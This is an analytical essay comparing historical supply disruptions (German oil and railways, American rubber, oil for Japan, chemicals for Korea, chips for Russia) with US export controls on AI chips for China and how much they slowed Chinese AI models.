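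Analysts disagree about how much the bombing contributed to the collapse. The political scientist Robert Pape and the historian John Mosier attribute much of it to the loss of oil fields to advancing armies, especially the Romanian fields around Ploesti, which Soviet troops took in August 1944. Parramore, who disagrees, was a doctrine specialist for the US Air Force and so not a neutral judge, but the dates support him on aviation fuel, because output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July, before the Soviets arrived.

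Romania matters more for other fuels. The Ploesti refineries supplied about a quarter of the Axis powers' refined oil. Bombing cut their output from 186,000 tons a month to 81,000 in May. Parramore says they had stopped producing before the Soviets arrived, but the Survey says the Soviet occupation ended the supply. Either way, Germany lost its best alternative source of motor fuel and diesel while its synthetic plants were failing.

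### Oil or railways?

In September 1944 the Allies also began bombing railways and canals inside Germany much more heavily. The number of freight cars loaded on German railways fell from about 900,000 in the week ending 19 August to 550,000 in the week ending 23 December and 214,000 in the week ending 3 March 1945. Coal piled up in the Ruhr while locomotives elsewhere stood idle because they had none. The Survey called the transport campaign "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy."

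British investigators agreed, and they had good evidence that bombing caused the fall in rail traffic. Harrison and Voth describe how the investigators compared 31 railway districts during 1944 and found that the 23 bombed districts accounted for the whole decline. The evidence that the fall in rail traffic reduced weapons production is weaker. War production fell a month or two after rail shipments did, but by then Germany was also losing territory, steel and fuel. Solly Zuckerman, who led the British team, had argued for bombing transport during the war, so he had a stake in the answer.

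The oil campaign came first and did more than the transport campaign to stop planes and tanks from moving. Aviation gasoline had almost disappeared by September, when most factories were still working normally. The transport campaign did more to stop the factories. Total industrial output held up fairly well through November, then fell sharply from December.

The effects of bombing the fuel plants and the railways also overlapped. Fischer-Tropsch plants in the Ruhr stopped production at about the time the rail attacks began, and Parramore found no records showing whether bomb damage or a lack of coal stopped them. Harrison and Voth think the attacks on transport did so much damage because they broke every supply chain at once. If so, that damage is weak evidence that losing one industry can make an economy collapse.

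### When a bottleneck attack does serious harm

The bearing and fuel campaigns suggest a simple rule. A loss of supply starts to do serious harm when it outlasts the months of cover, after allowing for any supply that remains:

length of outage > stock ÷ (essential use − remaining supply)

If the German air force could have halved its 1943 fuel use, to 76,000 tons a month, without serious harm, its stock of 440,000 tons would have lasted about six months. This assumes production stayed at the September 1944 level of 5,000 tons a month, leaving 71,000 tons a month to come from the stock. Repairing the damage from one round of raids took less than six months, but the campaign went on for almost a year.

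If users can reduce essential use below the remaining supply, their stocks never run out, however long the outage lasts. This is roughly what happened with bearings. An attack on a bottleneck therefore works only if users can't absorb the loss by cutting waste or substituting, and the outage lasts long enough to exhaust their stocks. Air superiority and repeated raids mattered because they prolonged the outage. Outages also last longer when production is hard to move.

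Advanced chipmaking easily meets the condition that the disruption last long enough. The Germans could restart the Leuna plant in days because most of its heavy equipment survived and they had the materials for repairs. A leading-edge chip factory takes years to replace, so one severe loss could last longer than the entire oil campaign, without repeated attacks. Chipmakers could soften the loss by diverting production from phones and laptops to AI, much as Germany diverted nitrogen from farms to ammunition.

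Chips differ from fuel in how long existing stocks last. An aircraft burns fuel on every flight, so an air force with no deliveries must eventually stop flying. Chips are durable, so those already in data centers keep working after deliveries stop.

A halt in chip deliveries would limit a lab's growth, whereas the German air force lost the ability to use planes it already had. The chip industry's closest equivalent to aviation gasoline is probably the gases and chemicals that factories consume every day. A factory that ran out of one of them would have to stop production.

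## Embargoes and sanctions on key inputs

A country can lose a vital input while its factories stay intact, because an enemy captures the source or a supplier refuses to sell. These cases resemble a chip cutoff more closely than most bombing does, since the buyers keep their machines and engineers and lack only one input. The results vary a lot. The loss of rubber in 1942 seriously endangered the American war effort, while Japan's 2019 export controls gave South Korean chipmakers a difficult few months.

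### American rubber, 1942–45

*The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) reports that by April 1942 Japan had overrun the plantations of Southeast Asia and cut the United States off from 97 percent of its natural rubber. About 70 percent of rubber went into tires, where no other material could replace it.

The American rubber stockpile peaked that month at 634,000 long tons (2,240 pounds each), enough for just under ten months at the 1941 rate of 781,000 a year. Officials had claimed a year earlier that the stock would last three years. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending for war industry, thought a cutoff unlikely and refused to pay more for rubber. In February 1941 he cancelled a planned synthetic rubber program. He reportedly said it was good that the government had insured its stored rubber after a fire destroyed at least 15,000 tons of it that October.

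The government first reduced demand. It imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles per hour because a study had found that tires lasted four times as long at that speed as at 65. It also rationed gasoline nationwide to save tires rather than fuel. The Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt appointed in 1942, wanted drivers to average no more than 5,000 miles a year. Rubber use fell by half that year.

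Replacing the lost supply took longer. Chemists knew how to make a general-purpose synthetic rubber, GR-S, from butadiene and styrene, but nobody made butadiene commercially. The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants. The table shows total rubber use in long tons (from Field) and GR-S output in tons (from PSLC, a polymer science site). The 1941 output figure comes from American Affairs and covers all synthetic rubber.

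| Year | Rubber used, natural and synthetic | Synthetic rubber made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1941 | 781,000 | 230 |
| 1942 | 394,000 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 489,000 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 711,000 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | – | 756,042 |

The first large butadiene plant opened a year after the fall of Singapore, and synthetic rubber took another year to become plentiful. It could have come sooner, but oil companies had designed the program around petroleum, which was expected to yield cheaper butadiene in the long run but required complex, untested plants. Plants that used alcohol were simpler, and whiskey distillers could supply some of the alcohol. Three alcohol-based plants made about three-quarters of all the butadiene produced up to June 1944.

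Synthetic rubber was also an imperfect substitute. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product and could not use it at all in aircraft and heavy truck tires. By 1944 synthetic rubber was piling up unused while the stock of natural rubber shrank to 94,000 tons. The War Production Board expected natural rubber to run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan.

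The Board's head of rubber programs said after the war that no vehicle had stood still for lack of tires and that no military operation had been delayed. Field disputes this and argues that the shortage helped rule out an invasion of France in 1943. He estimates that an invasion that year would have required 222,000 extra tons of rubber, about 83,000 more than the remaining stockpile of natural rubber. But the 222,000 figure is the rise in American rubber use from 1943 to 1944. Some of that rubber probably went to users who had been waiting for tires since 1942, so the estimate may be too high. Landing craft were also in short supply, so rubber was probably one of several obstacles to an earlier invasion.

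A larger rubber stockpile would have been much cheaper than the synthetic program, but the government would have had to buy it before the war. Field estimates that buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace all the wartime synthetic would have cost about $780 million, compared with roughly $2.2 billion to build and run the plants.

### Oil for Japan, 1941–45

The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japanese assets. On 1 August, Roosevelt stopped exports of motor and aviation fuel. The order still allowed other petroleum products in prewar quantities, according to the United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil*, but the Japanese archive JACAR describes a ban on all oil. The freeze may explain the difference,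 since Japan would have struggled to pay for the products still allowed with its assets frozen.

Nobody outside Japan knew how much oil it had. In June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo collected estimates ranging from 6 million to 10.8 million tons and thought the higher figure was closer to correct, according to Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024). One of his sources put yearly use at about 5.9 million tons of crude oil and gasoline. At that rate, the stock would have lasted 12 to 22 months in peacetime, and a naval war would have used it up faster.

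Japan's war minister told students in September to economize, but saving fuel could only postpone the problem. The government could withdraw its troops to get the embargo lifted, or it could seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan used about half a million tons of oil during each month of negotiation, which left less for the war that would follow if the talks failed. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Japan had to seize new supplies by the end of 1941. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor to protect its advance on the oil fields.

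U.S. State Department records show that American officials had held back from an oil embargo partly because military advisers warned that the United States was not ready for war.

The conquest supplied Japan with oil for a while. By August 1943 tankers were bringing home about 1.75 million barrels a month, according to Financial History (2020). At that rate, they would deliver 21 million barrels a year, about two-thirds of the 32 million that CIMSEC says Japan used in 1941. American submarines then began to concentrate on the tanker routes. Shipments fell to 300,000 barrels a month by October 1944 and to almost nothing by April 1945.

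The embargo failed to make Japan withdraw and probably brought the war forward. Japan's leaders had some time because of their oil stockpile, but they also had a reason to strike early because it was shrinking. A government that lost access to advanced chips might likewise consider taking the factories by force. That would be less likely to work than seizing oil wells, because chip factories depend on foreign parts, materials and servicing that an invader would probably lose.

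### Chipmaking chemicals for South Korea, 2019–23

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean electronics firms needed. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible displays. In 2018, Japan supplied 88 percent of South Korea's photoresist imports by value, 32 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports and 21 percent of its fluorinated polyimide imports, according to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024).

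Japan's controls fell short of a full embargo. Exporters had to apply for a license for each contract, and the controls on photoresist covered only the kind used in EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 percent of the customs category by quantity. Korean buyers also seem to have rushed to stock up, since photoresist imports from Japan spiked that month.

Hydrogen fluoride was the most affected input, with Makioka and Zhang estimating that Japanese exports to South Korea fell by 97 percent in the third quarter of 2019. Korean firms bought more from Taiwan and the United States, and South Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports held up about as well as its imports of comparable products. In the same quarter, the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that buyers had switched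 to the expensive EUV kind. Samsung's new Belgian supplier was a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company, so part of the solution was to buy from a Japanese firm's operation outside Japan.

South Korea also built up its own suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix had been reluctant to use Korean materials because they considered Japanese ones better, according to Aju News' *Material company Soulbrain confident of localization with government support*. The controls gave them a reason to reconsider. By 2022 Japan's share of hydrofluoric acid imports had fallen from 32.2 to 7.7 percent, but its share of photoresist imports had fallen only from 88.3 to 77.4 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. SemiMedia (2025) puts Japan's photoresist share at 65.4 percent in 2024, still about two-thirds five years after the dispute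 began, though its starting figure is also higher.

South Korea never faced a complete cutoff. Japan allowed three-year licenses for some photoresist in December 2019 (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*) and lifted the remaining curbs in 2023. The volume of Korean chip exports dipped in late 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and Makioka and Zhang do not consider the evidence conclusive. The case shows that chipmakers can replace some specialized chemicals within months when other suppliers exist, but it is much weaker evidence about inputs that have only one supplier.

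### Chips for Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports to Russia of goods that had made up 36 percent of its imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025). These governments gave priority to 50 types of goods used in weapons, including chips, bearings and machine tools. The sanctioning countries had supplied more than half of Russia's imports of these goods, according to the Ukrainian KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026).

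Russia had prepared by stockpiling chips. In an earlier edition of the tracker, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, adding about two months of normal Dutch supply to its stocks.

Imports of the priority goods still fell to well under half their earlier level. From late 2022 they recovered, mostly through China, whose share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to around 75 percent. Imports of bearings and optical parts, which many countries make, probably fell very little. Advanced chips were harder to replace. Hong Kong became the main source of the most sensitive chips, but its shipments hardly made up for even the lost Dutch supply.

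Much of the recovery came from Western goods rerouted through third countries. Egorov and colleagues found that Russia's imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries rose by nearly 150 percent, and that about two-thirds of the increase originated in the sanctioning countries. Pressure on intermediaries could close some of these routes. India's monthly sales of one group of electronics to Russia rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September after the US Treasury warned Indian banks. Using a model, *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* also finds that targeted bans on third countries reduced Russia's imports of critical technology.

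Researchers disagree about how far imports recovered. In July 2026 Risinger and Hilgenstock reported that imports of the priority goods were still below prewar levels. But *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre 2025) found that other suppliers had fully replaced the lost Western volumes for 73 percent of strategic products by 2023. The KSE figures rely on what Russia's trading partners report, and the KSE researchers acknowledge that this undercounts evasion.

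Egorov and colleagues estimate from Russian customs records that total imports of sanctioned products fell 27 percent through 2023 relative to other products. Imports of the sanctioned products could still have risen in absolute terms. If the war would otherwise have raised Russian demand for these goods by half, a 27 percent shortfall would leave imports about 10 percent above their prewar level, but far below what Russia wanted to buy.

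Russia also paid more for its imports. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of strategic products from countries that had not sanctioned Russia rose by 122 percent, mostly because sellers raised their margins. Bank of Finland researchers found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere (The Moscow Times, 2025). According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13 percent fewer, so the average price roughly doubled.

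Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what other customers paid for the priority goods. But across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices stayed below 50 percent for most of the war and appears to have shrunk recently. These estimates depend heavily on method, and some of the higher prices may reflect better models within the same customs category. Common products remained fairly cheap, and TechSpot reported that suppliers of ordinary processors expected prices to rise by only 10 to 12 percent in 2025.

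The sanctions hurt Russian companies. Egorov and colleagues compared firms that had imported goods that were later sanctioned with firms that had not. The exposed firms lost about 14 percent of their output, and those in science and technology lost about 20 percent. Competitors did not make up the lost output. The losses were about as large in 2023 as in 2022, so stockpiles and rerouted imports had not solved the problem.

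The effect on weapons is harder to judge. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that Russian arms makers lack microelectronics and other inputs, while Kuzio, in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*, stresses that the arms industry has expanded since 2022. Both are probably right, because military spending rose enormously and arms output could grow even while missing parts held it back. Egorov and colleagues found that some military suppliers lost revenue too, but we can't work out from those losses how many missiles Russia failed to build.

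### Success rates in large datasets

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues compiled the best-known dataset of sanctions, which covers 174 cases since the First World War, and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. Robert Pape examined an earlier version, in which Hufbauer's team had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, which would put the success rate at about 4 percent. Much of the disagreement was over whether sanctions or something else, such as military force, had produced the result.

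These rates measure whether the target changed its policy. By that standard, the oil embargo on Japan failed. But governments also use sanctions to weaken a rival's industry, an aim that Egorov and colleagues call economic warfare. Russia's high-tech firms produce less than they would without sanctions, even though Russia has not left Ukraine. For a chip cutoff, lost output matters more than political concessions. Sabatini and Isard (2025) add that enforcement problems affect whether sanctions succeed, so a low success rate may partly reflect weak enforcement.

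Datasets of imposed sanctions are also biased, and it is hard to say in which direction. If a threat of sanctions is enough to make a government back down, nobody imposes them, and the dataset omits the success. Governments may also avoid sanctions that they expect to fail or to start a war, as the United States did for years with oil exports to Japan. A comparison of exposed and unexposed firms within one country, like the one for Russia, is more useful here than a success rate across a century of disputes.

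### Leakage, markups and new industries

Bombing destroys goods or the means to make them. An embargo usually leaves them in the world, where somebody can resell them. Leakage is the part of the lost supply that reaches the target by another route. If substitutes from other suppliers count as well, the loss that remains is roughly:

remaining shortfall = direct loss × (1 − share replaced)

In Russia the direct loss was 55 percent and other routes replaced about half of it, leaving a shortfall of about 27 percent. In the rubber case the direct loss was 97 percent and other routes replaced almost none of it, because Japan held the plantations. The loss of Taiwan's factories would be more like the rubber case, because smugglers can reroute existing chips but can't make new ones. Supply through other routes matters much more for restrictions aimed at one country, such as the American controls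 on AI chips for China.

When embargoed goods leak through, the target pays more for them, and the harm depends on their share of the total cost of what it is building. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $10,000 of chips. If the chips' price quadruples, the missile costs 3 percent more, which a government at war will pay. If chips make up half the cost of a data center, the same price increase would raise its total cost by 150 percent, so a fixed budget would buy only 40 percent as much. Russia's ability to absorb high markups is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer could do the same.

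An embargo also gives domestic producers a market they lacked before. American companies had little reason to make synthetic rubber while natural rubber was cheap, and Korean chipmakers had preferred Japanese chemicals. Both countries could build new capacity safely, whereas Germany had to rebuild its fuel plants under repeated bombing. But domestic producers can't always replace the imports. Russia replaced some fairly complex radio equipment but not simple cables, according to bne IntelliNews. New capacity can also take too long to help. After the fall of Singapore, Congress paid for plantings of guayule, a desert shrub that yields natural rubber. The plants needed four years to mature, and farmers plowed most of them under before they produced much.

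### Higher costs in a race

Embargoes rarely stop production, but they can still make a competitor fall behind. If Field is right, the rubber shortage helped delay the invasion of France by a year, even though American industry survived it. Worse inputs can also set a competitor back, and Russia seems to have had to accept some. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that it had moved toward cheaper suppliers even as prices rose, which suggests lower quality.

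With compute, a simple calculation converts a shortfall into time. If a developer's compute grows by a constant factor each year and a restriction removes a fixed share of it, then:

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − shortfall)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Suppose compute triples each year, as the world's total did in 2025. A developer with 27 percent less compute than it would otherwise have reaches any given amount about three and a half months late. Without any leakage, a 55 percent shortfall would mean a delay of almost nine months. If the restriction also slows growth, the gap keeps widening. If two developers started with equal compute, and one's doubled each year while the other's tripled, the first would have less than a third as much as the second after three years.

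These are delays in compute, and the delay in AI capability could be longer or shorter. A delay of three and a half months could change who leads if the competitors are two months apart, but probably not if they are two years apart.

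## US controls on AI chips for China since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips while allowing sales to most other countries. This is the largest deliberate test so far of whether a chip shortage slows frontier AI. China now has far less AI compute than the United States, but its best models are only months behind. One reason is that Chinese labs kept getting access to American chips. By 2026, they did so mostly by renting chips in other countries, which the US government did not try to stop until November 2026.

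### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change in US policy |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Bars the fastest AI chips and many chipmaking tools from China without a license |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first rules |
| December 2024 | Adds HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for Nvidia's H20, which halts sales |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 again in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
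| January 2026 | Begins considering sales of the much faster H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Requires licenses for data centers abroad that rent out many advanced chips to Chinese companies |

The first rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept full arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly. After a year, the United States banned these too, and Nvidia offered the H20. Its arithmetic speed is about 15 percent of the H100's, which makes it poor at training new models, but it has plenty of fast memory, which makes it good at running trained ones.

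The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, so allowing its sale was a much bigger concession. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This time the Chinese government limited the imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

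The November 2026 rule covers rented computing power and is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a very small cluster by current standards. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above that level have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

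The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. Nvidia went further and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) in *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO*.

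Congress may soon make the controls harder to reverse. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. The bills would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, require companies to track exported chips, and restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools.

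### How much compute China has

The best recent measurement covers a single site, a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips probably filled them. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or between 3 and 12 percent across the range. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

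Electricity doesn't explain the difference. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. These figures include data centers not built for AI, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. But if the figures are roughly right, China has over 40 percent as much data center power as the United States and mostly lacks the chips to use it.

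Huawei's total output is also small. By the end of March 2026, it had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 600,000 of the older 910B. The 910B is slower, but even if it matched the 910C, these chips would total about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and less than 6 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies worldwide had sold by the end of 2025. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

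China's overall share is harder to estimate, because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and buy from other domestic designers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) put it at about 15 percent in March 2025, compared with 75 percent for the United States. The paper's dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the true share could be quite different. China's share has probably fallen since then, because the rest of the world has added chips much faster than Huawei can make them.

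The controls on chipmaking tools are a large part of why Huawei can't make more AI chips. ASML has never been allowed to ship an EUV machine to China, so SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to print fine patterns by repeating steps on older machines. This takes longer and ruins more chips.

HBM is a second limit. Each 910C uses eight stacks, and the December 2024 rules cut off the Korean supply. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 of these chips. Huawei has announced its own memory for the newer Ascend 950, which may loosen this limit.

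Even Huawei's sales so far may overstate what China can make by itself. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 1.5 million Ascend chips sold by March 2026 needed about 2.4 million dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (Allen, 2025) reported that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies that Huawei bought through other companies. Most of the Ascend chips sold by March 2026 could therefore contain dies made in Taiwan. The November rule makes such purchases harder by giving foundries fewer ways to show that an unapproved customer's chip isn't meant for AI.

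### How far behind Chinese models are

A common way to measure the gap is to count the months between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI did this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

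More recent figures are less rigorous. In internal discussions in October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, put the gap at about three to six months. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays this from The Information, a technology news site. The researchers know the Chinese models well, but the estimate shows no sign of a systematic method. It does suggest that the gap has not widened much after four years of controls.

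Both figures probably understate the American lead somewhat. They compare released models, and American labs have stronger unreleased ones. Developers can also train a model to do well on known benchmarks without making it equally good at other work.

China lags the US by much more in compute than in models. If compute triples each year, a developer with one-fourteenth as much as its rival is 2.4 years behind in compute, and one with a twenty-fifth as much is 2.9 years behind. These ratios compare single sites and chip designers, so they don't show exactly what any one lab can use, but only a very large error could reconcile a compute lag of two or three years with a model lag of a few months. Chinese labs must have had more compute than China's own chips could supply, or needed less of it to match a given American model, and both seem to be true.

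### Stockpiles and smuggled chips

Chinese companies bought chips early when they expected a rule to tighten. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first controls. The rules came too late to affect those chips, which still work, but a cluster of that size soon became relatively small. It would equal only a few thousand H100s, a few percent of Horinger.

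Huawei's stocks of Taiwanese dies and Korean HBM have mattered more, but Huawei uses them up as it builds chips and will then have to rely on SMIC and Chinese memory makers. Its output could therefore stay steady for a year or two while a control is already restricting its supplies, then fall below what recent sales suggest.

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If most were about as fast as an H100, the median would amount to more than one Horinger. That is a lot of compute for a Chinese lab, but about 1 percent of what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

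Smuggling has continued since then. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. However, Parekh reports that a crackdown in late 2025 made smuggling harder and pushed Chinese labs toward renting.

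### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without bringing them into China by renting a data center in Malaysia. Until November 2026 this was generally regarded as legal, though the new rule's claims about some past deals are contested. Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100-equivalents this way in 2026 and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). A million is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and probably more than all the Ascend chips Huawei had sold by March.

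Some of China's best models depended on rented chips. Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and that access was vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese labs can do without American chips.

The forecast of 2.8 million predates the new rule. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Chinese firms were trying to rent more capacity abroad in early November because they expected tighter rules, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). But renting early protects them less than stockpiling would, because a rented chip is much easier to take away than one in a warehouse. Some companies will presumably use intermediaries to hide their involvement, as Russian importers did.

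If rented chips make up half the compute that Chinese labs can use, and that compute triples each year, losing all the rented chips would set the labs back about seven and a half months in compute.

### Domestic chips

Chinese labs can shift some work to Huawei's chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Even if the chip is not yet good for training, using it to answer users' questions frees Nvidia chips for training or experiments.

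Training on Ascend is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve its chips, the systems that connect them and its software by 2030, but not to catch up with Nvidia, because the export controls limit its most important ways of scaling up. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

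### Efficient training

DeepSeek became famous for training capable models on few chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on 2,048 H800s that took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, which may have needed far more compute. The H800s had been legal to buy, and they did arithmetic as fast as H100s. DeepSeek's main handicap was the slower links between chips, which its engineers worked hard to get around.

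DeepSeek's training run still shows that a strong model needed much less compute than many people had assumed. That doesn't mean efficiency can close the gap with the United States. Better methods help China catch up only if American labs don't already have them or can't use them as well. DeepSeek published its methods, and American labs could apply them to far larger clusters.

### Distillation from American models

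Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It can save a trailing developer much of the compute the leading one used to work out how to produce good answers. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models to build competitors.

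Nobody has a good measurement of how much distillation contributes. According to a separate Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. Their figures imply that distillation narrows the gap by about three to six months. This is a guess, but the researchers have little obvious reason to exaggerate how much they depend on American models.

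OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. According to Chinese researchers, the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

### Whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point to the compute figures. China has the money, electricity and engineers to build very large data centers, but its biggest sites are far smaller than the biggest American ones. The reaction to the November rule also suggests that American chips still matter a great deal to Chinese labs and that domestic chips are not an adequate replacement. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many of his colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training altogether.

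Critics of the controls can point to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which Everlyn and colleagues cite in placing China at the frontier of AI development. In the critics' view, the controls reduced Nvidia's sales and encouraged China to build its own chip industry, while better methods made the missing chips less important than American officials had hoped.

The evidence that the controls limited China's compute is stronger than the evidence that they slowed its models. They clearly reduced the amount of advanced compute inside China. The limits on chipmaking tools and HBM have probably done more lasting damage than the limits on chips, because they also hold back domestic production. Up to late 2026, the controls seem to have delayed Chinese models only modestly, perhaps by a few months. But it is too early to say that they failed to slow Chinese AI, because the most important source of foreign compute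 stayed open for four years and a fair test of tight controls began only with the November rule.

That test will be hard to interpret because the United States restricted renting within three months of the American labs' crackdown on distillation, and Nvidia stopped its licensed sales in the same period. If the gap grows to nine months during 2027, the lack of chips and the lack of outputs from American models will both be plausible explanations.

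### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls depends on how good Chinese models would have been without them, which can't be determined from the current gap between Chinese and American models alone. Suppose that gap is five months. If Chinese labs would otherwise have caught up completely, the controls delayed them by five months. If they would have been four months behind anyway, because they lacked money or because American labs had a head start, the controls delayed them by one month.

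The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Comparing exposed firms with unexposed ones worked for Russia, but that method is hard to apply in China because every frontier lab there needed the same chips. Developers in Europe could buy Nvidia chips freely, but a comparison with them would mostly reflect differences in funding and talent.

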